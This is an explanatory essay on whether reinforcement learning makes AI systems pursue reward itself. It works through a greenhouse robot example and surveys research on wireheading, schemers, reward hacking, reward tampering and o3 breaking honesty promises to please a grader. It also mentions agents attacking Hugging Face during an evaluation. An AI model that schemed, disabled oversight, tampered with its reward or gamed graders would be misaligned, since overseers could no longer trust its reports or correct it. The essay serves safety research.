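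The two of them seem to have different agents in mind. A program that ranks its plans by predicted reward will take the blueberry, while one that ranks them by its existing preferences may not. Christiano's argument is harder to dismiss, because it assumes only that reward is sometimes given for something other than the task.

Turner has since dropped his 2022 assumption that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, before the agent had any concept of reward. Language models are pretrained on text that discusses reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it that already exist. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training will not by itself produce a system that reliably gives up doing the task if it can get reward some other way, and interferes with the reward signal to do so.

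### How value moves to earlier events

Turner's argument concerned agents that learn without an explicit model of the world. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that have one. The agent Byrnes describes cannot look up its reward function. It learns from experience how good things tend to be, and it plans with those learned values. He compares the learning rule to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires whenever a reward is higher or lower than expected. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it credits whatever the agent happens to be thinking about.

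The learning rule for V(h) given earlier is an example of temporal-difference learning, which revises each estimate using the one that follows it. Suppose on every run the greenhouse heater comes on, the air warms, the thermometer moves into range, and then a reward of 1 arrives. All the values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The table shows the values after each run and how far the reward exceeded the robot's expectation when it arrived.

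| Run | Heater comes on | Air warms | Reading in range | Surprise at the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

On the first run, only the reading gains value, because it comes immediately before the reward. On the second, the value of the warm air rises to 0.25, because it leads to a reading already worth 0.50. The heater gains value in the same way on the third run. By the tenth run, the robot values the heater coming on almost as much as the reward, and it predicts the reward before it arrives.

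Byrnes gives two reasons to doubt that an agent that learns this way will mainly want its reward signal. The first is that credit goes mostly to things that come slightly before the surprise, and the signal doesn't come before itself. He calls the second "finders keepers". Suppose the robot discovers after the tenth run that a register in its memory holds the reward. By then the reward exceeds what the robot expects by only about 0.001, so almost no surprise is left to give the register value. Similarly, people who learned to like sweets as children don't start craving particular neural signals when they find out which ones sweets produce.

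He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent would like more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares only about reward. People mostly have the weak drive, and he expects the same of agents like these. He concludes only that a robot with a reward button might leave it alone.

The grower still has reason to worry, because the thermometer reading kept its value when value moved back to the warm air, and it ended up with the highest value in the table. If the robot finds that a warm cloth produces the same reading, it can get the 1.00 value without heating any air. Byrnes also thinks learning may favour simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, and an in-range reading is simpler than the condition of the air around the plants.

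If a language model already understands graders and rewards when training begins, it could learn to pursue reward or a grader's approval before it learns to value the task. Further training could then reinforce that goal instead of teaching the model to value the task.

### When the reward stops

A learned value fades if the reward stops and learning continues. If the greenhouse reward stopped after the tenth run, the value of an in-range reading would halve on the eleventh, and the loss would spread back to the warm air and the heater. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies this problem using a simulated caregiver who eventually leaves.

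The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 when it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary PPO agent soon stopped reaching the square. A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal reward model, which supplied the rewards after the caregiver left. This agent continued to reach the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

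The internal model also helped when agents trained with one obstacle moved to harder grids with five, where it was their only source of reward for reaching the square. They did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and almost as well as agents that still received the real rewards. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square, which was possible only if the agent first moved a boulder aside. With the internal model, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

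An internal model trained on too little experience had the opposite effect. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached fewer goals. It had found a loop that the model scored highly, and it kept repeating that loop without touching the green square.

Once the caregiver had left, every step forward brought the ordinary agent a penalty and no reward, so the learning algorithm trained it to stay put, whatever it had been pursuing before. With learning switched off, it would have kept looking for the green square. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent had only ever wanted the caregiver's approval. The other agent's persistence is no better as evidence of an acquired desire, because the researchers had built in a substitute reward. The results do show that an agent's behavior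 after its reward goes away depends heavily on whether it is still learning.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver could make the mistake of rewarding the agent for moving the boulder, because the agent's part of the job is then finished. Without some way to infer what the reward was for, the agent would learn that moving boulders is the goal.

### Motives that earn the same score

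If several motives lead to the same behaviour in training, the rewards cannot show which one an agent has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses what he calls the behavioural selection model to think about this. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, he asks which patterns of thought would lead to actions in training that make those same patterns likely to survive into the finished system. He describes three families:

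- Fitness-seekers want to survive selection, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward, for its own sake.
- Schemers have some other long-term aim and seek reward because getting through training would give them the power to pursue it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower wants, such as fixing the answers to known tests and flattering the user, that happen to add up to a high score.

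The best-adapted members of all three families behave alike in training. After training, a schemer may disable the systems that oversee it, while a kludge probably won't do anything very ambitious, because its motivations fit only the situations it trained on.

Something other than the score then determines which family training produces. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because every task reinforces it. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to keep working out that reward serves its real aim, and training may gradually remove reasoning that never changes the schemer's behaviour. Mallen does not regard any of this as certain.

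Even "wants reward" can describe several motives. An agent might want a high total for the current episode, or a high return on the action it is taking now. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, these two motives lead to the same choices. They could lead to different choices if the agent had a chance to seize control of its reward over many steps, since an agent that cared only about its present action would not care about the later ones. An agent might also want to remain in use, and give up reward to do so. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders judges that reinforcement learning is most likely to produce agents that want reward on the current episode, but finds the answer far from obvious.

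*Physics of RL* turns the point about general goals into a toy model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that do not. If *p* is the share that do, the expected reward is

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where local skill is how well the system does by simply applying what it has learned about that task. Reward-seeking spreads while it scores better, and local skill improves in the meantime.

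Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. At first, 1 attempt in 1,000 reasons about reward. Each round of training on a task doubles the odds of such reasoning, until local skill catches up after five rounds and reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage. With one task, the share rises to about 3 per cent. If the system trains on two tasks at once, and reward-seeking carries over between them while local skill does not, the odds double ten times and the share reaches 51 per cent. With three tasks it reaches 97 per cent. Training on a wider variety of tasks could therefore make a system seek reward even when no single task would have done so.

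The simulations in *Physics of RL* follow the same pattern, and reward-seeking needs more tasks the rarer it is at the start. The post warns against taking the details seriously, because real reasoning does not divide neatly into two kinds, reward-seeking might depend on local skill, and nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real training run.

### The air, the reading or the register

To apply the selection model to the greenhouse, suppose three robots are equally capable but have different goals. One wants the air temperature in range, one wants the thermometer to read in range, and one wants a high number in the register that holds its reward. On most days, heating the air satisfies all three. On some days the heater is too weak, and only a warm cloth on the thermometer will bring the reading into range. On a few days the thermometer is broken, and the only way to get a reward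 is to edit the register. The table gives the total reward each robot earns over 100 days.

| Training days | Wants warm air | Wants the reading | Wants the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 ordinary, 10 with a weak heater | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 85 ordinary, 10 with a weak heater, 5 with a broken thermometer | 85 | 95 | 100 |

On ordinary days, selection favours none of the robots over the others. A physical reward can then produce concern for the task only if something else favours that concern, such as what the robot was paying attention to when the first rewards arrived. Concern for the score gains an advantage when the robot can find and exploit mistakes in the check. Concern for the signal gains a further advantage only when tampering with the signal has earned reward during training.

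The first row shows why a clean training record proves little about what a robot pursues. A robot that pursues the number could earn 100 on ordinary days and then edit the register the first time it can.

Mallen's model leaves out several influences, including a system's reflection on its own motives, which he thinks may matter more than selection. He also expects motives to change after training as AI systems gain memory and begin to influence one another. A language model's initial training matters too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a reward for cheating might matter more for the sort of character it suggests than for the cheating it strengthens. Turner similarly worries that models will have read that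 clever AIs always want reward and will come to act that way.

### Cheating, tampering and motive

Evidence from language models is mostly about reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Turner complains that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as a program that contains the expected answers to its unit tests. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which a model could do from habit, from a wish to look successful, or from a wish for reward.

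An Anthropic study from 2024 tested for something closer to the second kind. The researchers trained versions of Claude on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, then put them in a setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his prediction. But we can't tell from these results whether a model never considered tampering or considered it and held back. The few cases of tampering are equally hard to interpret, because the training had been leading up to it. The models were also much less capable than today's.

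In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that training on overt reward hacking can make a model behave worse in situations unlike those it trained on. A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the exploit, so that using it is no longer disobedient. The fact that this helps suggests that the model learns from how it interprets the cheating as well as from the reward. However, more than one motive could explain the wider misbehaviour.

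### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One can learn more about a model's motives by changing what it believes will earn reward and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

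The researchers used invented documents rather than a line in the instructions because a model might not believe an odd claim in its instructions, or might recognise the situation as a test. In one example they give, a model sided with users over graders because it reasoned that the graders would reward this.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. Each figure is based on roughly 300 attempts.

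| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The earlier version became more honest after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets contained so much about honesty.

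Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions on average sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so the models had not simply become more suggestible. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 after other researchers had trained it to hack rewards.

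These results are much better evidence about motive than a count of cheating, because the task stayed the same and only the model's belief about the grader changed. They show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, but not that it cared about a number in a computer's memory. In the greenhouse example, the experiment distinguishes the robot that wants warm air from the other two, but not those two from each other. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, it also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that a released model would normally get.

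What models write about their reasons is a weaker guide. The two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of the tests designed to bring this out, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes acted on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. An agent could want to understand a scorer because it wants a high score, or because it wants something that a high score would bring.

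Mallen describes an experiment that might distinguish some of these motives. Developers would honestly offer a system full control of its own training inside a sealed container, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A system that wanted only reward on the current episode should accept. A schemer should decline, because accepting might persuade the developers not to release it. A system that cared about its task should also decline, so accepting would reveal more than declining. The system would have to believe the offer, and if developers trained it not to accept, it might learn only to distrust such offers.
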